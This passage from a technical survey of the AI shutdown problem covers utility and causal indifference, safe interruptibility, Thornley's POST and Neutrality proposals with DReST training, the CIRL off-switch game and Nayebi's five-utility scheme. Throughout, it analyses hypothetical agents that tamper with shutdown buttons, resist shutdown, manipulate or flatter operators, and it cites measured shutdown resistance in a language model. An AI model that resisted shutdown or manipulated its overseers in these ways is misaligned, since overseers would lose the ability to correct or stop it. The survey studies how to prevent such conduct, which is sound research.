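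Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short of this standard in some cases, and they do not settle how close a method must come to be safe enough. In his thesis, Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular of how to create an incentive for an AI system to give its overseer all the information she needs.

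## Utility indifference and causal indifference

An agent that expects more utility from running than from stopping has a reason to avoid being asked to stop. Two related methods try to remove this reason by changing what the agent maximises. *Utility indifference* adds a compensating term to the utility function, so that the agent neither gains nor loses if someone requests shutdown. *Causal indifference* scores the agent under interventions that set the request, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing it.

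### A detonator and a random event

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone guarding an AI system, ready to blow it up if it rebels. A capable system would take control of the explosives or the guard before rebelling. But if it valued being blown up as highly as a successful rebellion, it would have no reason to do so. The developers cannot set the two utilities equal by hand, because they do not know what the system would gain by rebelling.

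Armstrong instead connects the explosives to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, so that they very probably go off if X = 1. For each possible history up to the event, let U₁ be the utility the system expects if X = 1, and U₀ the utility it expects if X = 0. The new utility function subtracts U₁ and adds U₀ in every world where X = 1. Both outcomes then have an expected utility of U₀, so the probability of X = 1 makes no difference to what the system does beforehand. Nobody needs to understand the original utility function to make this change.

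A quantum measurement suits the method because its probability stays fixed. Armstrong also warns that a system that can redesign itself might undermine the method, for example by raising the value of rebelling in worlds where the event never happens.

A human's request to shut down is different because it depends on what she has seen, which in turn depends on what the agent has done. This difference causes one of the main problems with the later versions.

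### The compensation term

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that might manipulate the process by which they acquire new values. Soares and colleagues draw on this work to adapt the method to a shutdown button. They want a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

As in the previous section, H = 0 is a request to shut down and H = 1 lets the agent continue. Let R^N be the agent's utility function for normal operation and R^S the one for shutdown. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and the chance of a request is 0.5. Without compensation, the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it tampers with the button to cut the chance of a request to 0.1, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so it would give up as much as 2.4 in utility to tamper.

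A fixed bonus of 6 for shutting down would solve the problem for these numbers only. If the agent's prospects improved until normal operation was worth 20, shutdown would still be worth 10, and the agent would again want to prevent it. If they fell to 5, the agent would prefer shutdown and might do something harmful to make its programmers press the button. The payment must therefore change with the agent's prospects:

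> f = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0]

Both expectations depend on the agent's first decision, D1. After a request, the agent's utility is R^S + f. If q is the probability of a request, its total expected utility is

> (1 − q) E[R^N | H = 1] + q (E[R^S | H = 0] + f)
>
> = (1 − q) E[R^N | H = 1] + q E[R^N | H = 1]
>
> = E[R^N | H = 1].

The probability q cancels out. In the example, f = 6 and the agent expects 10 whether or not it tampers with the button. If tampering would lower this value even slightly, the agent leaves the button alone. Once a request arrives, D1 is in the past and f is fixed, so the agent's best option is to maximise R^S, which means shutting down.

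Carey and Everitt restate this method as Algorithm 1, but its last line gives the utility after a request as R^N + f when it should be R^S + f, as in Soares and colleagues. Carey repeats the error in his thesis. With the printed formula, the agent in the example could ignore the request, keep running and collect 10 + 6 = 16, so it would have a reason to seek requests but none to obey them.

The timing of the agent's estimate of its forgone reward also matters. Carey's earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), examines a naive version that sets the compensation to the reward the agent expects at the moment it reaches the button. Such an agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button, or by turning itself into an agent without one. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the reward the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

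### When the request carries news

A utility-indifferent agent, before it learns whether there is a request, acts exactly like one that maximises R^N and is certain that no request will come. Soares and colleagues show that this can lead it to press its own button.

Suppose R^N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so E[R^N | H = 1] rises from 5 to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands.

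In causal terms, the mistake is to condition on H = 1 instead of intervening to set it. Conditioning means considering only the cases in which the button stays up. Because the arm adds an arrow from the coin to the request, these are the cases in which the coin landed heads. The intervention do(H = 1) holds the button up however the coin lands, so it gives no information about the coin.

| Agent's choice | Value of R^N, conditioning on H = 1 | Value of R^N under do(H = 1) |
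|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 |

The same mistake is more dangerous when the agent relies on people to press its button. Such an agent might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that its programmers will shut it down. If the programmers tend to shut it down after events it regards as good news, it has an incentive to change the programmers. Armstrong's original version avoids these problems because the result of a quantum measurement gives no evidence about earlier events.

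### Intervening on the request

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left the details to others. Jessica Taylor's *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) describes a way to do it that again uses a random event. The event has three possible outcomes, and the agent cannot see which one occurs. With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, another mechanism presses it automatically. Otherwise, the button works normally.

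The agent's utility is qR^N if the first mechanism operates, (1 − q)R^S if the second does, and zero the rest of the time. Here q is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The die is independent of everything else, and each mechanism sets the button by force, so the agent's expected utility is

> ε (q E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + (1 − q) E[R^S | do(H = 0)]).

The agent cannot affect the button's position in the cases that count, whether it acts on the button or on a person who might press it. The agent can see the button but not the die, so it has to respond to every press as if the press might count.

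Carey and Everitt's Algorithm 2 gives the two cases equal weight and chooses the policy that maximises

> E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

This is a path-specific objective of the kind Farquhar and colleagues defined. The request is the delicate variable, and a fair coin replaces the human's rule for making requests. D1 no longer affects H, but it keeps all its other effects. The agent's expected utility is then half the sum above, and halving every policy's score does not change which policy is best.

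Carey and Everitt draw a single diagram for both methods, in which the agent imagines that D1 has no influence on H. They say utility indifference sets H to 1, while causal indifference gives both values of H some probability. For utility indifference, the diagram is accurate only if conditioning on H = 1 gives the same result as setting H to 1. The two results differ when something else, such as the coin, affects both the request and R^N.

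### Preparing to be stopped

An agent that acts as though no shutdown request will come has no reason to prepare for one. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent about to start a construction project must write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can write software that stops the machines safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but they prove that a utility-indifferent agent will not accept any loss of R^N, however small, to do so.

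Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project is worth 10 if nobody can stop the machines and 9.9 if someone can. After a request to stop, R^S is 4 if the machines stop and −100 if they carry on.

| Machines | R^N if there is no request | R^S after a request | Compensation f | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be stopped | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 | −90 |
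| Can be stopped | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The developer included the −100 to discourage unstoppable machines, but the compensation cancels it. Compensation that offsets all the utility lost by being shut down also offsets the utility lost by being shut down badly. Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the problem with the coin, because it follows from the balancing itself.

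Causal indifference has no such compensating term, so the −100 counts in full. The agent builds stoppable machines even if a real request is very unlikely, because the weight on shutdown does not depend on how likely a request is. With Taylor's adjustable weight, the agent would build unstoppable machines only if q were above about 0.999. As q approaches 1, her version becomes a form of utility indifference.

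Taylor also expects the agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it knows whether to pursue R^N or R^S. A developer might not want either behavior.

### Side effects of ignoring the real cause

Taylor identifies two problems with her own proposal, both of which arise because the agent ignores the normal connection between the button and the person pressing it.

The first problem is that the agent will accept bad bets. Suppose the button always works and the programmer reaches for it half the time. Someone offers the agent a bet that adds 3 to R^N if the programmer tries to press the button but it stays up, and subtracts 1 if she leaves it alone. Under do(H = 1), the button stays up whatever she does, so the agent values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. In reality, the agent can never win. A utility-indifferent agent would refuse this bet, but would bet at any odds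 that nobody will press the button, since the compensation would cover its losses.

The second problem is worse for human control. Suppose that if the button fails, the programmers will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Under do(H = 1), the agent continues even when the programmers have tried to press the button, so the cases it takes into account include some in which they then use the bombs. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by manipulating the programmers psychologically. The intervention removes the path from the agent's decision through the button, but leaves a path through the programmers' other attempts to stop it. The programmers could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thinks this is brittle and unrealistic.

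### Switching objectives and interrupting agents

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat shutdown as one case of a more general problem. A developer may want an agent's reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate the event. She may also want the agent to act as though an event will never happen, or to switch from one reward to another without preparing for the switch.

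In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands at the door to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three. Staff check one visitor in a hundred and fine the robot 1 if it made a mistake. The robot earns about 0.5 per visitor if it judges by appearance and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband.

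One solution is to give the robot a *corrective reward* when it moves to the bar. This equals what the robot could still have earned under its old reward, minus what it now expects under the new one. Selling drinks then no longer gives it a reason to hand out extra wristbands, so only the fines affect its choice at the door. The fines average 1/300 per visitor if it judges visitors by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance. After the move, it serves drinks as intended.

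The corrective reward has the same form as f, but it depends on everything the agent has observed by the time of the switch. If the agent in the coin example saw the coin land tails before it was shut down, it could have earned nothing more under its old objective, so it would get no compensation. Building the arm would then be worth 5, the same as watching. Before the switch, though, the agent would still act as if no switch were coming, so it would still build machines that nobody could stop. Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward from its program, though a slightly smaller deduction for the new reward would make the arrangement more stable.

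Another of their solutions resembles Taylor's die. The robot is rewarded for serving drinks to adults and penalized for serving them to minors, but only for visitors whom the staff happen to check. The robot cannot influence who gets checked or how old they are, so extra wristbands earn it nothing. A third solution bases the reward on what would have happened if the robot had followed some default policy, such as checking everyone's identification. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this is unsuitable if people want to use the event to control the agent, because the agent responds to a hypothetical event instead of the real one.

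*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) applies indifference to agents that people interrupt repeatedly during learning. The reward stays the same, but the interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for working outdoors and 6 for working indoors, but staff carry it inside on half its outdoor trips, and it gets nothing for those trips. If it learns from its average reward, it will value going outdoors at 5 and stay inside. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as though the interruptions will not happen, so it keeps going out. Some common learning algorithms already have this property because they estimate the value of a situation from the best action available, even if someone prevents the agent from taking it. Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but does not give it a reason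 to keep the interruption mechanism working.

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models agents that can reason about preserving their own utility functions. Holtman explains in an online discussion, *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, that the paper defines six mathematical properties, five of them taken from Soares and colleagues, and proves that an agent has all six under certain conditions. Carey and Everitt list his paper among the indifference methods and say that no existing algorithm meets all four informal criteria for corrigibility. Both claims can be true because the formal properties in Soares and colleagues concern the shutdown button, while the informal criteria also forbid deceiving the programmers about other matters.

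### What the methods guarantee

Carey and Everitt ask when each method produces a shutdown instructable policy, meaning one that is obedient and cautious and ensures the human is vigilant. For both methods, they set R^S to −k if the agent doesn't shut down and 0 if it does.

Proposition 16 says that utility indifference returns a *weakly* shutdown instructable policy for some value of k if:

1. every policy whose first decision maximises E[R^N | H = 1] ensures vigilance;
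2. after any such first decision, the agent can still obey every request that the human actually makes;
3. under every policy, there is some chance of a request and some chance of no request;
4. every policy is cautious.

Proposition 17 says that causal indifference returns a fully shutdown instructable policy for some value of k if:

1. for every sufficiently large k, the policies that maximise its objective ensure vigilance and are cautious;
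2. at least one obedient policy exists.

The proofs show that with a large enough k, the agent loses more by disobeying than it could gain from R^N. For utility indifference, this holds only if the agent can still obey when the request arrives, so the second condition has to rule out first decisions that create unstoppable machines. Causal indifference requires only that at least one obedient policy exists, because the penalty also applies to first decisions that would make obedience impossible. It also guarantees that the agent would obey requests the human never makes, since its objective includes do(H = 0) however she behaves.

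Both propositions assume, without proving, that indifference makes the human vigilant. This is their first condition, which Carey and Everitt call a *bridging assumption*. An agent with nothing to gain by influencing the request might well leave the human's judgement alone, but neither objective requires it to.

### Manipulation for another reason

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 shows how the bridging assumption can fail. A user is equally likely to want the agent to continue (L = 1) or to stop (L = 0). She asks for what she wants unless the agent manipulates her, in which case she may fail to ask for shutdown when she needs it. The agent earns 1 for continuing and an extra γ > 0 for manipulating her.

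They report that both methods manipulate the user and give her an expected utility of −1/4. The equations printed in Carey's thesis do not produce this figure. It does follow if a manipulated user's request depends on a fair coin, and if continuing is worth 3 to a user who wants it and −4 to one who does not, while shutdown is worth 0 to both.

| User wants | Coin | Request without manipulation | Her utility | Request after manipulation | Her utility |
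|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To continue | Heads | Continue | 3 | Continue | 3 |
| To continue | Tails | Continue | 3 | Stop | 0 |
| To stop | Heads | Stop | 0 | Continue | −4 |
| To stop | Tails | Stop | 0 | Stop | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **1.5** | | **−0.25** |

An agent with utility indifference maximises E[R^N | H = 1], which is 1 without manipulation and 1 + γ with it. An agent with causal indifference has the same scores, because an obedient agent incurs no penalty under do(H = 0). Both agents therefore manipulate the user, then do what she asks. They are obedient, and shutting them down would do her no harm, but she is not vigilant when she wants to stop and the coin lands heads.

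The agent gains γ whatever the human asks for, so influencing her request is not its reason for manipulating her. A chatbot might be in this position if flattering its users earned it more and also made them worse at judging when to leave. Compensating it for lost conversations would not change what it earned from flattery.

Removing γ would not fully solve the problem, because the agent would then be indifferent between manipulating the user and leaving her alone. It would not give up even 0.01 of R^N to explain something she needed to know. Path-specific objectives had a similar drawback in the reporting game.

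The agent in Example 25 might also leave the user with a false belief that it does not share. Under the causal definition, this would still not count as deceiving her into letting it continue, because the agent does not intend to cause her decision. Indifference can therefore remove an agent's reason to influence a shutdown request without ensuring that the human knows enough to decide correctly whether to make one.

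## The shutdown problem as a problem about preferences

The indifference methods adjust a given utility function. In Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an agent must neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. Thornley instead asks which preferences would lead an agent to do either. He answered in 2024 with a theorem, which Thorstad restates.

### Thornley's theorem

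Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that someone presses an agent's button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower this chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Call its prospects after a press P and its prospects without one U. Each is a *lottery*, a set of possible futures with a probability for each. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. **Menu-independence:** its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
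2. **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. **Monotonicity:** it prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
4. **Indifference to equal swaps:** moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference to it.
5. **Backward induction:** it predicts its own later choices and uses them to value its present options.
6. **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** it does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

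Thornley proves that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably act to prevent the press, while one that prefers P to U will reliably act to cause it. In our reconstruction, the agent uses backward induction to work out P and U in advance. Assumptions 4 and 6 let it ignore which action led to them, so its options differ only in the chance of a press. If it prefers U to P, then by monotonicity it prefers a 0.9 chance of U to a 0.5 chance, and a 0.5 chance to a 0.1 chance. By transitivity and menu-independence, these preferences determine its choice among all three options. The argument doesn't require a utility function or any special concern for survival.

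The theorem allows for an agent with no preference between P and U. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) explains that for most agents, a slight change to either option is enough to create a preference. If an agent is exactly indifferent between running for one day and running for two, a single extra paperclip on the second day can make it prefer the longer run. The compensation terms in the previous section are meant to maintain this exact indifference, whereas Thornley wants a lack of preference that does not depend on keeping the options equally valuable.

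### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

A *trajectory* is roughly an agent's whole life, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

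Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. X is a one-step trajectory with 1 paperclip, Y is a two-step trajectory with 2, and Y⁺ is a two-step trajectory with 3. Under POST, the agent prefers Y⁺ to Y but has no preference between X and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because if X had the same utility as both Y and Y⁺, then Y and Y⁺ would have the same utility. The agent's preferences are therefore *incomplete*.

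Thornley argues that such preferences are ordinary. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A big enough change would give most people a preference, but under POST no number of extra paperclips creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

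Incomplete preferences can leave an agent open to exploitation. The paperclip agent might swap Y⁺ for X, then X for Y, and end up with something worse than it started with. Some researchers therefore expect capable agents to complete their preferences. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but he thinks that matters little if developers can train agents to do it.

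A more immediate worry is that an agent that chooses at random between short and long trajectories will resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that competent agents will not face such choices outside training, because every action leaves some chance of each trajectory length. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never learn that it was wrong, and would accept absurd bets against that length occurring. Choices outside training are therefore between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and POST allows preferences between those.

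### From POST to neutrality

To predict these choices, Thornley extends POST to lotteries and adds the principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability from one to another. For example, someone who has no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel will not bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin.

Together, these conditions imply *Neutrality*. Suppose two lotteries have the same possible lengths, and the first is at least as good as the second given each length and better given at least one. A neutral agent reliably chooses the first, however the two lotteries distribute probability among the lengths. Thornley's example gives a paperclip agent two options:

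| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late.

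Thornley proves in general that a neutral agent never resists when resistance is costly in this sense, provided it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. He expects resistance to be costly in almost every situation, because it takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals. The result holds even if the agent's goals are badly wrong, so he offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers neither align an agent's goals nor make it reliably averse to resisting.

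A neutral agent might still block its own shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley argues that copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that creating a capable successor that isn't neutral would probably require a training process, which people could more easily notice.

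Another exception arises when surviving after resistance is evidence of power. Suppose the agent in the table expects 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resists and shutdown is late, because success would show that it was powerful. Resisting is then worse given early shutdown but better given late shutdown, so Neutrality does not determine the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after token resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would devote few resources to resisting and would rarely succeed. In his example, token resistance raises the chance of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

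Neutrality also leaves many useful choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Thornley therefore adds assumptions that imply a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises

> Σ u_l(X_l),

where X_l is the lottery X given that the trajectory has length l, and u_l is a utility function for trajectories of that length. The sum leaves out the probabilities of the lengths. If utility is the user's money, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

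Leaving out the probabilities can also lead to poor investment decisions. If the later payment were $1.50 and the chance of still running were 0.99, investing would be worth about $1.49 on average, but the agent would take the dollar, because 2 is more than 1.5. Developers could reduce this problem by training the agent to give more weight to lengths they consider likely.

Neutrality+ also gives a definite answer in the case about evidence of power, but an undesirable one. With equal weights, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent reliably resists unless a better option, such as token resistance, is available.

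### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and others train agents to satisfy POST with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). An agent plays the same environment repeatedly and receives less reward for choosing a trajectory length it has chosen before. It cannot observe or remember its earlier choices.

Suppose an agent plays twice and can earn 1 each time, but only half that if it repeats a length (the discount is invented for illustration). If it always chooses the same length, it earns 1.5. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent would have to remember its last choice. Without that memory, its best policy is to choose each of two lengths with probability one half, which earns 1.75 on average.

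The agents move around *gridworlds*, small grids of squares where they collect coins and can press buttons that delay shutdown. Researchers evaluate a policy π with two scores. One is the entropy of the trajectory length L:

> Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l | π) log₂ Pr(L = l | π).

With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the policy chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one nine times in ten, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The other score compares the coins C that the agent collects with M(l), the most that any policy can expect to collect in l steps:

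> Usefulness(π) = Σ Pr(L = l | π) × E(C | L = l, π) / M(l).

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with DReST and found that they became both useful and neutral by these measures. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and to language models. Their agents scored 11% above the baseline on Usefulness when trained with PPO and 18% above it with A2C, both standard training algorithms.

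These scores measure how randomly the agent chooses between the lengths it can select. Inferring that the agent would give up nothing to avoid shutdown in the outside world depends on Thornley's further assumptions about competent agents, which the Neutrality score does not test.

### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that the Usefulness measure can miss a loss of performance. In his example, a game lasts 2 steps, or 5 if the agent presses a button. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both score a perfect 1 for Usefulness, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

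Thorstad adds that the loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. This is true of the number of coins lost, but a neutral agent still plays the long game half the time, so when the game has two possible lengths, it always collects more than half as many coins as an ordinary agent would.

The example is also closer to Thornley's training environments than to the uncertain choices he expects after training, but the drawback remains in those choices. Suppose a timer will probably shut an agent down tonight because the user forgot to extend it, and the agent could spend $1 of her money to extend it. If we read the paperclips in the earlier table as dollars, paying raises her expected earnings from $1.20 to $1.80. A neutral agent does not pay, for the same reason that it allows deliberate shutdown. Developers therefore cannot remove the drawback and keep the protection unless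 they find another way to distinguish a forgotten timer from a deliberate shutdown.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he does not pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. His mistake is ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax-dodger would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail, whereas a POST-agent has no such preference between a longer life and a shorter one. Its choice is therefore consistent with its own preferences, although its user may care a great deal about how long it runs.

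### A request as evidence

Thorstad's other main criticism concerns the theorem. In Thornley's model, the agent decides what to do about the button before anyone asks it to shut down. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human can make a request, and argues that this step changes the agent's choice in two ways.

First, the agent updates its beliefs: it now thinks a press is more likely, but it also has evidence that something will go badly wrong if it continues. An agent that would otherwise have preferred U to P may now prefer P. Second, the request becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care about tampering in itself, but it will care about tampering after someone has asked it to stop, so the sixth assumption fails for this agent.

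Both replies assume that the agent cares about what people want. An agent that cares only about paperclips gains no new reason to stop when asked, unless it expects people to punish resistance. Thorstad accepts that indifference to human wishes would restore Thornley's conclusion, but says that anyone using the theorem to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe must defend the assumption of indifference. That is a strong assumption about an agent that has received an urgent warning. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured a resistance rate of up to 11.7% in one language model, but such evidence does not establish indifference. But Thornley designed POST for cases where alignment has failed, so the possibility that alignment will succeed is not an objection to having POST as a backup.

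### Deference from uncertainty

Thorstad's point about beliefs underlies *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. The agent's objective is the human's utility, which it does not know and has to infer from her behaviour. In their *off-switch game*, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether it should act.

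Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −1. The human knows which value is correct, and switching the agent off is worth 0.

| Agent's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never makes mistakes | 0.6 |
| Wait for a human who is wrong with probability e | 0.6 − e |

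If the human makes no mistakes, waiting is best for the agent because she stops the action only when it is harmful. The agent defers because her decision contains information it lacks, not because it has a separate motive to obey.

This reason weakens if the human is unreliable or the agent is confident. In the example, the agent stops waiting once the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. If it were 95% sure the action was good, it would stop waiting once she was wrong more than 5% of the time. The agent's confidence may also be misplaced. If its prior beliefs wrongly rule out the human's real preferences, it can overrule her in exactly the cases where it needs correction. Carey's earlier paper on CIRL also raised this problem.

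*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers cases where the human and the AI each have private information. Even a perfectly rational human may then make a decision that the AI knows to be mistaken. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer to the human more or less often. Nayebi (2025) explains in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that the human learns something from the AI's choice to defer, so the effect of new information depends on how both of them respond.

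Carey and Everitt connect CIRL with their own definitions in Proposition 18. A CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, if:

1. it can tell from its observations what she values;
2. it controls whether it shuts down;
3. she never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better;
4. it knows everything she observes, apart from her values, which the first condition covers.

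In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it is uncertain about the human's values, whereas this result requires the agent to know them. An agent that knows them can stop at the right times without treating the human's request to stop as an instruction.

### When the agent misreads the human

In Carey and Everitt's Example 26, an operator is equally likely to want 0, 1 or 2, and the agent can do any of these. The agent first decides whether to manipulate her. If it does not, she accurately reports what she wants. If it does, one kind of operator reports the next number up, returning to 0 after 2. The text describes a second kind who always reports accurately, but the policy it gives for her works only if manipulation moves her report one number down, so this section uses that version.

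Suppose 0 means "stop", and stopping is worth 0, doing the right task 1, and doing the wrong task −1. These payoffs reproduce the averages that Carey and Everitt report, apart from a small bonus for manipulation. The table shows an agent that manipulates the operator, assumes her report has moved up, and subtracts one to correct for this.

| She wants | Report moves up | Agent does | Her utility | Report moves down | Agent does | Her utility |
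|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stop) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **2/3** | | | **−2/3** |

If manipulation is worth an extra 0.1, the agent will manipulate the operator if it is more than about 93% sure which kind she is. She then gets what she wants every time if the agent is right about her, and never if it is wrong. Even when it is right, the agent ignores a request to stop from an operator who wants 2. An agent that left her alone and followed her report would average 2/3 with either kind of operator, without needing to know which kind she was.

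The example shows why learning about human values is not enough to make an agent follow instructions. The agent treats the operator's report as data and interprets it using a theory of how she produces it. Disobedience does no harm if the theory is right, but the operator cannot correct a wrong theory by issuing instructions, because the agent uses the same theory to interpret them.

### One reward or five

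Nayebi argues that the problem comes from maximising a single reward. In Proposition 1, he concludes that no single reward function can make an agent satisfy, throughout a certain class of environments, five criteria from Soares and colleagues: the agent must shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent its own shutdown, have no incentive to cause it, create only corrigible agents, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. In these environments, the agent earns nothing after it is switched off, and some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward. The agent can also rewire its reward so that every later step earns a constant amount, more than twice the largest ordinary reward.

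This result depends on the agent counting the rewired rewards as gains. An agent that judged the future by its present goals, as in the original account by Soares and colleagues, would have no reason to rewire itself just to get higher rewards.

Nayebi's alternative adapts the partially observable off-switch game and gives the agent five utilities in order of priority.

| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
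| 1. Deference | 1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting or switching off without it |
| 2. Switch access | Minus any expected change in whether the off switch works |
| 3. Truthfulness | 1 if all the agent's messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Low impact | Minus the average expected change in a set of other measures of the world |
| 5. Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

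The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. Nayebi requires gaps between them:

> α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
>
> α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
>
> α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c is a constant between −1 and 0 that concerns the impact penalty. If B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Acting without permission then lowers the agent's utility by 20 compared with waiting. The agent could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from low impact and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It gains nothing from switch access by acting, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and only then pursues the task.

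The weighted sum is still a single number. The human is protected because the agent earns utility for waiting and cannot change that utility within the single-round game. Thornley would class this as training an agent to be averse to resisting, which he thinks developers may fail to do reliably.

Nayebi also bounds the effect of imperfect training. With the weights above, the chance that the agent fails to wait, lies or has an unwanted impact is at most 3.2ε, where ε combines errors in the learned utilities and in planning. The bound requires the learned utilities to be nearly right for every possible history, including unfamiliar ones, where Thornley expects training to fail. A later theorem extends the guarantee to several rounds and to agents that create other agents. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent arbitrarily modified by an attacker will ever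 violate corrigibility, though checks over a limited period can be practical.

The second and third utilities do not meet the informal criteria for corrigibility. The switch-access utility penalises any change, so an agent would lose as much by repairing a broken switch as by breaking a working one, even though Soares and colleagues want corrigible agents to make such repairs. The truthfulness utility covers only literal truth, so it would give a full score to the estate agent who says that cheap parquet shines and to one who keeps silent about the neighbours. An agent that had to wait for permission could still try to get it by choosing which truths to tell.

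Corrigibility does not guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that a corrigible policy can be harmful and that an incorrigible one can be beneficial. For example, an agent may wait for a human's decision, and the human may approve a harmful action. To show that his five utilities benefit the human, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, and then applies Carey and Everitt's proof.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) draws on all three approaches. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human, and pairs each act with a variable for whether to shut down. Preferences about the act and preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other.

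### Causal assumptions without a diagram

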